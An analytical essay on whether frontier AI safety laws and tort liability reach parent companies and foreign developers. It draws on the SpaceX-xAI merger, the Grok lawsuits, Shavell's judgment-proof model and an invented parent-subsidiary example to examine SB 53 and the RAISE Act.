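# Whether AI safety obligations follow developers across corporate structures and borders

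## Corporate groups, borders and the duties of AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have legal duties to keep those systems safe, and these duties have multiplied in the past few years. California and New York have laws on *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws require large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The European Union regulates large general-purpose models under its AI Act. Under older law, a company in any industry may also have to compensate people injured by its carelessness.

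Each of these duties belongs to a particular legal person, but what people call "a company" is usually a cluster of legally distinct companies, often in several countries. A developer could have one of them train a model and another release it, or could do both from a country with no AI law. Few courts have considered whether the duties would still reach the people and the money behind an AI model. Most of what lawyers know about this question comes from disputes over oil, mining, asbestos, cartels and privacy.

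### Companies as separate persons

Under the rule of *separate legal personality*, each company is its own legal person. It owns property, signs contracts, goes to court and owes debts in its own name. A second rule, *limited liability*, means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The two rules usually apply together, but not always. An unlimited company in English law, for example, is a separate legal person, but its members must cover its debts if it fails.

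Law students usually meet both rules in *Salomon v Salomon*, which the House of Lords decided in 1896. Aron Salomon, a London boot maker, sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the shares, and members of his family held the rest. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that it was merely Salomon under another name, so he should pay its debts. The Lords rejected this argument because Salomon had formed the company as the statute required, and its debts were its own no matter how completely he controlled it.

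The same reasoning applies when the shareholder is a company. A company that owns another is its *parent*, and the company it owns is its *subsidiary*. Two subsidiaries of one parent are sister companies. *Affiliate* is a broader term for any person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent generally loses only its shares.

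Limited liability protects small investors as well as parent companies that pick a subsidiary's directors and approve its budget. The usual defense is that few people would buy shares in an airline if they could lose their houses over one crash, but that argument fits small investors better than parent companies.

AI developers are often corporate groups of this sort, though not always to limit liability. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) attribute the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI partly to concerns about AI safety. The best known is OpenAI's, which pairs a nonprofit with a for-profit business.

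### SpaceX and xAI

In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot and owner of the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so they were already affiliates. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), which the companies signed on January 31, describes the steps of the deal. SpaceX set up two new companies in Nevada. The first merged into xAI, and most xAI shares became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share each, which left SpaceX as xAI's only owner. Immediately afterwards xAI merged into the second, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

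SpaceX acquired xAI through a triangular merger, named for its three parties, which are the buyer, the target and a company that the buyer creates for the purpose. The deal was designed so that SpaceX itself did not merge with another company. A company that survives a merger normally takes on the debts of the one that disappears, so SpaceX would have taken on xAI's debts and pending lawsuits if it had absorbed xAI directly. Those liabilities ended up with X.AI Holdings LLC instead.

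According to Reuters' *Exclusive-The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, xAI's debts, legal liabilities and contracts stay separate from those of its parent, SpaceX, which helps insulate SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits over X. European regulators were then investigating X over sexualized deepfakes that Grok had produced. Debt mattered at least as much, since xAI had inherited $12 billion from X in 2025 and the combined business had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. The two-step merger let SpaceX take over without triggering loan terms that could have forced xAI to repay bondholders at once. It also let xAI's shareholders defer tax until they sold their new shares.

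The structure is lawful, and merger attorneys told Reuters that it is common in public-company deals because it can save tax and limit legal exposure. None of the people Reuters quoted mentioned AI safety law as a reason for it.

Reuters also stated that the deal protects SpaceX from "any legal liability" from xAI, which goes too far. Gary Simon, a corporate attorney Reuters interviewed, said only that the target's *prior* liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's. His wording allows for liabilities that the parent takes on by choice or incurs through its own conduct.

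SpaceX soon took on some of these debts by choice. In March it borrowed $20 billion and used the loan to retire $17.5 billion of X and xAI debt, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. Some of the old debt cost 12.5 percent a year, against an effective 4.58 percent on the new loan. So within about two months, the parent had borrowed to pay off debts that the merger had kept separate from it, because doing so was cheaper. The radio station KFGO, citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, reported that SpaceX or its affiliates had also guaranteed three xAI-related infrastructure leases worth about $20.2 billion. A landlord or a bank can ask for a guarantee before it signs, but people injured by an AI system have no such chance, which is one reason a thinly funded subsidiary is a safety problem as well as a problem for creditors.

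Whether a parent company is liable through its own conduct is now before the courts. On November 23, 2026, Oregon sued the parent, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., along with X Corp. and two AI subsidiaries, over sexualized images that Grok had generated, some depicting children (Silverman 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). New Mexico went further a week later and sued Musk personally, along with xAI and SpaceX (Willis 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*).

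Naming a parent company as a defendant does not show whether it will have to pay, and these suits are too recent for a ruling. The states also face a timing problem, because one study that Oregon cites covers images from December 29, 2025 to January 8, 2026, weeks before SpaceX owned xAI. To hold SpaceX liable for that period, Oregon needs a ground other than ownership.

Brand names are a poor guide to which company bears an obligation. Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) quotes Musk's announcement in May that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become simply SpaceX's AI products. Yet the group still had AI subsidiaries in November, by then under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, when Oregon sued them. In SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "SpaceX" means the parent and its consolidated subsidiaries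 together. That usage suits investors, who are buying into the whole group, but a court deciding who owes a debt has to ask which company incurred it.

### What the duties require

Some safety obligations are duties to publish or report, such as releasing a safety framework or telling a regulator about a serious incident. SpaceX told investors that xAI faces regulatory risk from the EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Meeting these duties costs little compared with training a model, so even a poor subsidiary can do it. Problems are more likely to arise over which company the statute covers and whether that company has the required information.

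Liability for harm is a duty to pay compensation afterwards. More than a dozen individuals are suing SpaceX over images that Grok made of them, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). The defendant's wealth matters a great deal in such cases, because a victim who wins against a company with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, known as a *judgment-proof* company, may collect next to nothing.

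Governments can also impose fines and obtain court orders. Virginia and Oregon are asking for penalties, damages and orders that would force the company to stop breaking state law. A fine, like compensation, is useful only if the defendant can pay it. An order must bind someone who can change the system, so an order that binds only a subsidiary may accomplish very little if the parent's engineers run the model.

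### Making a rule, holding a trial, enforcing the result

National borders divide a state's power in a way that corporate structure does not. Lawyers distinguish between a state's jurisdiction to prescribe (make rules that cover someone), to adjudicate (try them in its courts) and to enforce the outcome. A state can easily have one of these without the others.

A state's power to make rules reaches furthest abroad, and its power to enforce them reaches least far. States often use *extraterritorial* rules to regulate conduct abroad that has serious effects at home. To try a foreign company, a court also needs *personal jurisdiction*, meaning power over that particular defendant. In the United States this depends largely on the defendant's own dealings with the place where the court sits, so a Californian court cannot automatically try a company that causes an injury in California. Officials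 can seize bank accounts, servers or shares inside their own territory, but beyond it they generally need help from another country's courts.

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, formerly xAI, in the High Court in London after users generated sexualized images of her with Grok (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026). Her claim applies British privacy and data protection law to the way a foreign company designed and trained its model. The company has filed a defense denying liability. Asato also wants an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from manipulating her image. If she wins one and the company ignores it, the court's leverage will depend on what SpaceX owns in Britain or wants from the country.

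A state can put pressure on a foreign developer by threatening to shut its product out of the market, without having to find assets abroad. SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into Grok's images could lead to the loss of "access to certain markets," and added that this had happened before. According to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), it was unclear whether SpaceX as a whole could lose access or only xAI. A group that would lose its satellite business as well as its chatbot has far more reason to comply.

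### How a developer could gain distance

The simplest method is for a parent to give a new subsidiary just enough money to do the risky work, leaving little to pay for an accident. A merger or transfer can have a similar effect after the fact by moving the model, the staff or the profitable contracts into one company and leaving the obligations in another. The SpaceX deal moved nothing of value away from xAI's creditors, but the same legal tools could be used to do so.

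Other methods rely on geography. A developer can train its model abroad, so that no training takes place where the law applies. It can also release the model from abroad, which is easiest with *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, and a later order can't recover the copies. A developer can also withdraw from one market and go on selling everywhere else. xAI took a similar but smaller step in January 2026, when it said it had blocked Grok users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal." Most of these moves have innocent uses, and companies routinely set up foreign subsidiaries to hire people or be near customers. A court or regulator will often have to judge an arrangement without knowing the motive for it.

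### An invented group

Suppose a California company, Parent, has $6 billion in yearly revenue and wholly owns an offshore company, Subsidiary, which has $50 million in assets and no revenue. Parent supplies the staff, chips and money for Subsidiary to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the California and New York laws. Subsidiary releases the weights from abroad. An incident involving the model later causes $2 billion of damage, part of it in California and part in the EU.

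A rich parent with a weak AI subsidiary is a realistic enough pairing. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI at the time of the merger as billions of dollars in debt, with scant revenue compared to SpaceX. But the merger valued xAI at $250 billion, so unlike Subsidiary, which has almost nothing, xAI has something to lose in a lawsuit.

If the rules of separate personality and limited liability apply without exceptions, Subsidiary owes the $2 billion because it trained and released the model. Its assets cover 2.5 percent of that, so the victims go without the other $1.95 billion. The group's owners keep a business whose annual revenue is three times the damage. Parent loses its shares in Subsidiary, which are worth at most $50 million if Subsidiary has nothing else of value.

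The victims may struggle to collect even the $50 million. A Californian court would first have to find that it has jurisdiction over a company whose only visible act was to post a file online from another country. The victims would then have to enforce the judgment wherever Subsidiary keeps its money. A European regulator trying to collect a fine would face the same obstacle. Parent could argue that it had no duty to publish a safety framework or report the incident because it trained nothing. Whether that argument works depends on how each statute defines a developer.

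Several facts still count against Parent. Its employees did the work using its machines and money, and it could have stopped the release. It has offices and bank accounts in California, where officials can reach them. Much of the damage also happened in places with their own AI laws, whatever country the weights came from.

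## How limited liability changes the precautions a company takes

A company that can lose no more than it owns has a weaker reason to prevent a large accident than one that would have to pay for all of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because $100 million is the most that an accident could cost it. It might also spend too little on running the plant safely.

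### Shavell's model

Suppose a company spends x dollars on care and has an accident with probability p(x). This probability falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does H dollars of harm, and the company has assets worth A. Care and accidents together cost society x + p(x)H on average, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

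Suppose a company with assets A spends x on precautions, leaving a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. Under strict liability, the company must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. It can't pay more than it has, so if it weighs only average outcomes, it chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x) × min(A, H), where min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H. If A is at least as large as H, the company minimizes the same total as society would. If A is smaller, preventing an accident is worth less to the company than to the victims, so the company spends too little on precautions. Shavell proved that care rises with assets, and that a company with few enough assets takes no care at all.

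Suppose that in the invented group, a $20 million precaution, such as longer testing before release, would cut the chance of the $2 billion incident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The money it saves depends on who would have to pay for the incident.

| Who pays, and under which rule | Expected bill without the precaution | Expected bill with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, in full | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million |
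| Subsidiary alone, strict liability | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Subsidiary alone, negligence | $1.5 million | $0 | $1.5 million |

The precaution is well worth its cost to the group if Parent must pay for the harm, but not if only Subsidiary must. This can happen without anyone in the group being reckless. Parent's managers could all agree that the risk is 3 percent and still find that, under strict liability, the precaution costs the group $19 million more than it saves when only Subsidiary is liable. Subsidiary would need assets of $1 billion, 20 times what it has, for the precaution to save as much as it costs.

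The last row of the table shows what happens under negligence, the rule that a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the testing as reasonable care, Subsidiary can avoid liability entirely by testing, whereas under strict liability testing would only make an accident less likely. This somewhat stronger incentive makes testing worth its cost once Subsidiary has about $667 million, so negligence works better than strict liability for companies with assets between $667 million and $1 billion. If Subsidiary has only $50 million, it has far too little to lose for either rule to make testing worth the cost.

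Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than cash. In practice the $20 million for care would come out of Subsidiary's $50 million, leaving less for the victims. This raises the saving under strict liability only from $1 million to $1.2 million. The assumption matters more for the choice between rules, because negligence can lose its advantage over strict liability when care costs money, as MacMinn (2002) showed in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*.

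In the economic model, limited liability also affects whether the group releases the AI model at all. Even with the testing, the release costs society $40 million on average, half of it for testing and half from the remaining harm, so it is worthwhile for society only if its benefits exceed $40 million. The group benefits from releasing the AI model without the testing if the release brings in more than $1.5 million.

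### Evidence from polluting industries

If the model is right, a parent that gains protection from its subsidiary's debts should spend less on preventing harm. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave many parents this protection in *United States v. Bestfoods* by narrowing the conditions under which they must pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic site. Some regional appeals courts already applied a narrow test, while others made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. So the ruling changed the law for about half of the country's reporting plants and left it much the same for the rest.

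Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups of plants before and after the ruling, using emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so a change in one company's fortunes or in one chemical's regulation should not have driven the result. Over the next five years, plants whose parents gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste to the ground, relative to the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 percent.

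The details fit the model well. Plants without a parent company did not pollute more. The increase came from subsidiaries with weak credit, as expected if the ruling mattered only where a subsidiary could not pay for its own clean-up. Output and employment hardly changed, but the rate at which plants modified their production processes to reduce waste fell by 15 to 17 percent. Subsidiaries also became more likely to have a very poor credit score, which Akey and Appel link partly to parents having less reason to keep them well funded.

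The 5 to 9 percent figure is imprecise. Nearly 85 percent of the plants reported no ground pollution, and the study measured the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. The figure is therefore not the rise in total tonnage, and it could change depending on how the study handles plants that reported none. Akey and Appel found similar increases when they added 1,000 instead of one and when they looked at plants that had polluted the ground before the ruling. The ruling left other waste regulation in place, so the study measures the effect of weakening one incentive out of several. A company with no other safety rules to follow might respond more.

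*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines a legal change in the opposite direction. After a 2008 court decision involving Apex Oil, some companies could no longer use bankruptcy to shed certain clean-up duties, so their creditors stood to lose more. The paper reports that pollution then fell among companies that released the affected chemicals and were near bankruptcy.

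Companies can also respond to liability by having someone else do dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to move the work elsewhere before anyone sues. They found that between 1967 and 1980 small firms entered hazardous industries faster than general industrial trends would predict, and inferred that large companies were shifting risky tasks to small firms to avoid paying damages.

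This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries and how many were independent. The study may therefore be better evidence about outsourcing than about corporate groups. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found that small-firm production grew where companies faced claims over hazardous materials, but Ringleb co-wrote both studies. By contrast, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, an analysis of state pollution laws, found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

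Some evidence of motive is more direct. Hansmann and Kraakman quote the tobacco company Philip Morris as saying it created its holding company "to better insulate each business" from liabilities elsewhere in the group. They also report that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. These are only anecdotes, but they show that large companies have reorganized with liability in mind.

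### Should limited liability cover harm to strangers?

Limited liability lets people buy shares without risking their homes. It also means they don't have to watch the managers closely or check whether the other shareholders could pay their part of the company's debts. This makes it practical to hold small stakes in dozens of companies, as most investors do to spread their risk, and helps companies raise money, including for projects that benefit everyone.

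Many of the benefits of limited liability don't extend to parent companies, as the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel noted in 1985. A parent already watches its subsidiary, and if it has to pay the subsidiary's debts, its own shareholders still lose no more than their investment. The remaining benefit is that a parent can try something risky without endangering its whole business. That has some value when the project mostly benefits other people, as AI developers might say of their models, but it leaves the people the project injures to bear some of the losses without their consent.

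In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for harms to third parties. Lenders and suppliers, who can bargain in advance, would still have no claim on shareholders. If a company could not pay its victims, its shareholders would owe the shortfall in proportion to their holdings. Parent owns all of Subsidiary, so it would owe the whole $1.95 billion.

From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders pay their proportional share of a company's debts, apparently without serious harm to its economy. By 1844, England had nearly 1,000 companies with unlimited liability and tradable shares, some with thousands of shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman admit that this history is limited evidence, because accidents large enough to bankrupt a big company were rare then, and nobody had measured how shareholder liability affected safety.

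Two replies to the proposal for unlimited shareholder liability concerned enforcement. According to LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* (2026), Joseph Grundfest objected that shares would end up with investors in countries that refuse to enforce the rule. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that US law on jurisdiction would stop a single state, though not Congress, from adopting it. Hansmann and Kraakman answered her in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. They had already suggested in their first article that a country could bar foreign companies from doing business there unless they posted a bond or carried enough insurance.

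Both replies are strongest when a company has thousands of shareholders around the world. Subsidiary's only shareholder is in California, where a court could collect from it in a single lawsuit. Someone who accepts both replies could still support ending limited liability within corporate groups, as the legal scholar Phillip Blumberg suggested before 1991.

LoPucki's proposal is closer to that position. A new federal statute would hold liable whoever controlled a company when it did wrong, whether or not they held shares. Foreign owners would have to accept the authority of US courts, and anyone who left a judgment unpaid could not do business in the United States. Because liability would be fixed at the time of the wrongful act, Parent could not avoid paying by selling Subsidiary to a penniless buyer after the release but before the incident.

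### Does this apply to frontier AI?

A frontier developer can be judgment-proof even though training a model can cost billions of dollars. A company that spends that much usually has something to lose, but the company that trains a model need not own the resources used to train it. Subsidiary relied on Parent for all of those resources, and once it had released the weights, it could no longer sell exclusive access to them.

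Debt has a similar effect. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets get paid from those assets before accident victims, who share what is left with the other creditors. A developer could own $10 billion of data centers and have almost nothing for victims if lenders have claims on nearly all of that value. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this gives risky companies a reason to borrow more. The A in Shavell's formula is therefore closer to what the owners would lose than to the size of the business.

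Reputation is a better reason for optimism, because customers and regulators may blame the whole group for what a subsidiary does. Suppose the incident would also cost Parent some business. Testing cuts the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so under strict liability it pays for itself if the loss would be at least $950 million, about 16 percent of Parent's yearly revenue. A loss that large is plausible if people know the model as Parent's, but much less plausible if nobody connects its name with Parent.

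Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they stand to lose. But Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents to show that pollution by the chemical company DuPont, which eventually cost it around a billion dollars, was a rational gamble given the likely chance of detection. Liability, regulation and reputation all failed to stop it, partly because the company controlled the information. DuPont was a respected firm polluting under its own name, so a shared reputation does not guarantee that a company will be careful.

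Harm caused with AI could also be hard to trace to a developer. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove which model the attacker used if the weights are public, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs. So a developer may face less liability if it releases the weights, even though doing so is riskier.

The pollution studies are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in AI. Toxic waste is a routine by-product that plants measure every year, whereas a catastrophic AI incident would be rare. Managers who believed its probability was zero would skip the precaution even if Parent had to pay in full.

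Making parent companies pay would not solve the problem raised by the largest possible harms. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety program costing $10 million leaves a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, an advanced one costing $50 million leaves 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million leaves 0.1 percent. The comprehensive program is better for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

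Under strict liability, the developer adopts only the basic program, because the advanced one would cost $40 million more and save it only $25 million. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives it a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs, because a jury might find it not liable if it took enough care. His numbers support this for the advanced program but not for the comprehensive one. With the basic program, the developer's expected liability is at most $50 million, so even complete immunity would not justify spending the extra $190 million on the comprehensive one. At this scale, a company with $5 billion behaves much like Subsidiary. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would go further than one that made only the parent liable, because the parent's own shareholders would owe the remaining damages.

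### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

A company with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If Subsidiary insured itself for the full $2 billion, 97.5 percent of the premium would cover losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims. A government could require it to buy the insurance. If the insurer charged only its expected payout, the premium would be $60 million without the testing and $20 million with it. The testing would then save Subsidiary $40 million, the same amount it would save Parent if Parent had to pay in full. Subsidiary can't afford $60 million, so it would have to either do the testing or ask Parent for more money.

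This works only if the insurer can see whether Subsidiary did the testing. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and insurance removes even the weak incentive that Subsidiary had before. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, came to the same conclusion about insurance requirements in general. Insurers of AI developers would start without a long record of AI catastrophes to help them set prices or learn which precautions work.

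Lawmakers could instead require a developer to hold a minimum amount of capital. A $1 billion minimum would make the testing worthwhile for Subsidiary. It would also shut out a careful start-up that could easily afford the $20 million of harm it would cause on average but does not have $1 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that regulators could choose the right figure for each industry. They pointed to New York taxi companies that carried the minimum insurance the state required, which covered only a small part of the damage from a serious crash.

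They were more positive about combining minimum asset or insurance requirements with liability for parent companies and customers. In the 1970s many small, poorly funded firms handled hazardous waste in the United States. Congress then required them to hold minimum assets or insurance, and a later law let courts make some parent companies and customers pay for clean-ups. By 1991 the industry had fewer, larger and better-funded firms.

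Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) take nuclear power as a model for AI in *Catastrophic Liability*. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a US nuclear operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest that a similar cap could persuade frontier developers to seek certification from a federal body, which would require them to document their safety practices. Good documentation would also help insurers see how careful a developer is.

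The cap is harder to defend. It would ensure some money is available quickly, but harm beyond the cap would cost a developer nothing, so a rich company would be in much the same position as Subsidiary. The proposal therefore depends on strict certification.

Ramakrishnan favors regulation before release, partly because lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for risks, since thorough testing may produce evidence that victims later use against them. A rule that requires testing before release avoids this problem, and it works even if the company has no money to pay damages. Shavell saw two limits to such rules. Regulators have to know which precautions to require, and a company that complies does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may still take on projects that cost society more than they are worth. For the invented group, regulators would also have to decide whether to impose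 the rule on Subsidiary or on Parent.

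## Which company counts as the developer under AI safety laws

California's and New York's frontier AI laws put the safety duties on whoever trained the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, in the final form set by the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York's amendments follow California's wording closely, so the two laws share their main definitions and most of their gaps.

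### How the size test treats a corporate group

Under both laws, a *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Small and large developers have different duties.

| Rule | Applies to |
|---|---|
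| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large ones only |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments for each new model | Large ones only |
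| Send the state regular summaries of the risks of using models internally | Large ones only |
| Pay civil penalties for breaking these rules | Large ones only |

The last row means that a small frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law in both states but owes no civil penalty for it.

In the invented group, Subsidiary has no revenue, so if only its own revenue counted, it would not need a framework and could not be fined. Any rich company could then avoid both by training its models in a new company with no sales. Counting Parent's $6 billion in revenue makes Subsidiary a large frontier developer. Extra holding companies between the two would not change this, because the definition of an affiliate covers indirect control.

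Parent's revenue affects only how the laws classify Subsidiary. It does not make Parent a developer, require Parent to publish anything, or give either state a right to collect Subsidiary's penalties from Parent. Similarly, US colleges count parents' income when deciding how much aid a student needs, but the parents do not owe the student's loans.

The size test also has limits. Neither law defines control, so if Parent sold most of Subsidiary's voting shares to scattered investors, it could argue that the two were no longer affiliates, even if it kept paying for the training. The test counts revenue rather than funding, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing is not a large frontier developer, whatever models it trains.

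### Can a parent be a developer too?

Neither law limits a model to one developer. Parent would itself owe the duties if it "trained, or initiated the training of" the model and used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it.

The word "initiated" seems to help a regulator reach a parent company, because in ordinary English the person who orders a training run initiates it. But legislators may have chosen the word to cover runs still in progress. A large run can take months, and a law that covered only people who *had trained* a model would impose no duties on a developer until the run ended. The nearby phrase "intends to use" fits this explanation, since it covers a developer that has not yet reached the threshold. If "initiated" is only about timing, it does not help a regulator reach a parent that approved the budget and left the rest to its subsidiary.

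California's attorney general would have some support for the broader reading, because the state legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. New York's act has no such instruction.

For the hypothetical group, the word "trained" is probably more useful than "initiated" for identifying the developer. Parent's employees ran the training on Parent's chips, and a company acts through its employees. Parent's lawyers would reply that Parent only lent Subsidiary people and equipment. They could point to cloud companies, which rent out chips for training without becoming the developers of their customers' models. That comparison is weak here because a cloud company doesn't choose the data or run the training.

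Parent could lease the chips to Subsidiary at a market price, transfer the engineers to Subsidiary's payroll and let Subsidiary's directors decide when to start. Each step would make it more plausible that Subsidiary is the only developer, but Parent would give up some control over a valuable model. A parent that wants to run the project itself will find it harder to argue that it wasn't the developer.

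A corporate group might avoid the computing threshold by dividing the training among several companies. Both laws add together the revenue of affiliates but have no matching rule for computing. Suppose four subsidiaries train the model in turn, each using 0.75 × 10^26 operations and passing the weights to the next. The finished model has taken 3 × 10^26 operations, but no single company has used more than 10^26. A regulator could argue that the whole total counts toward the last company, because the threshold includes the original training run as well as later modifications. The company could reply that a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing. Both readings fit the text, and no court has chosen between them.

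### A "group of persons acting in concert"

New York's law might solve this problem because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert." SB 53 does not define the word, so a California court would probably give it its usual legal meaning, a human being or an organization such as a company. Under New York's definition, if Parent and Subsidiary are such a group, the group could be the person that trained the model. The four subsidiaries in the relay could also count as one person, which would have used all 3 × 10^26 operations.

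There is a good argument against this reading. New York would hardly need to add up affiliates' revenue if a corporate group were already one person. The law also refers to the "ultimate parent" of a large frontier developer, which suggests that the two are normally different persons. The phrase may be there only to cover informal partnerships and research collectives that never formed a company.

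The two ideas can coexist, though. Companies are affiliates because of who controls them, even if they do nothing together, whereas a group acts in concert only if its members take part in a common project. A sister company that sells furniture would count toward the revenue test but would not have trained a model. On this reading, the phrase covers Parent because it worked on the model, but would not cover a passive shareholder.

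Even a regulator who won this argument would still have to work out which member of the group must publish the framework and whether each member owes the whole penalty. The law contains no rule on either question, and the group itself has no bank account from which to pay. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the RAISE Act has the power to make rules and could try to answer these questions. California's route is slower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, including whether outsiders can verify who they cover, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

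### When the staff work for the parent

Several smaller rules also assume that the developer is a single company with its own staff. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who assess safety risks and report a serious danger. In the hypothetical group, those employees work for Parent. If Parent is not a frontier developer, the ban does not apply to it, and the employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. They also lose the benefit of SB 53's requirement that large developers provide an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter.

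It can also be unclear when the deadline for reporting an incident starts. California requires a report within 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that one has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If Parent's engineers find out, a court has to decide whether Subsidiary knows. Subsidiary probably does if the engineers were working on its behalf, since the law generally treats what an agent learns on the job as known to the principal. Subsidiary could still argue that the reporting period started only when somebody told its directors.

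When Subsidiary gives the model to Parent for use inside the group, its duties depend on whether Parent is a "third party." Both laws define *deploying* a model as making it available to a third party, but neither defines that term. If Parent is a third party, Subsidiary must publish a report on the model. If not, Parent's use looks like internal use, and the state gets confidential risk summaries instead, so the public learns much less.

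### New York's ownership disclosure

New York has one rule that directly concerns the people behind a developer. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. It must also pay a share of the new office's running costs.

The statement must give every name under which the developer does business, its addresses and three people whom officials can contact. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must file again every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes out of date.

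Parent owns all of Subsidiary, so the disclosure must name Parent whether or not Parent's shares trade on a stock exchange. Officials investigating the incident would know whom to contact, and could ask Parent for documents before determining whether it owed any duty. If the public could see the disclosure, it could also give Parent a stronger reputational reason to take care. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the law leaves unclear whether the list will include their owners.

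The bar on operating without a statement is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the office does not approve models and the law sets no safety test that a developer must pass before filing. A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day plus the fees it should have paid. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a full year, about what Parent takes in every half hour. The attorney general might put more pressure on a developer by seeking an injunction under New York's general law against persistent illegality in business, since an order to stop operating would cost the developer far more than the daily penalty.

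A company that wanted to hide its owners would therefore pay little to do it. The rule is more likely to work on large developers with offices and customers in New York, because they have little reason to break the law to avoid filing a form.

### The penalties and the damage

Suppose the invented incident happens in 2027, after New York's law takes effect, and the model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Suppose also that both laws apply to a model released from abroad, which is a separate question of territorial reach. Both laws define catastrophic risk to include more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident of this kind, so the $2 billion incident would qualify if more than half of the damage was to property. A fall in companies' share prices would not count toward that threshold.

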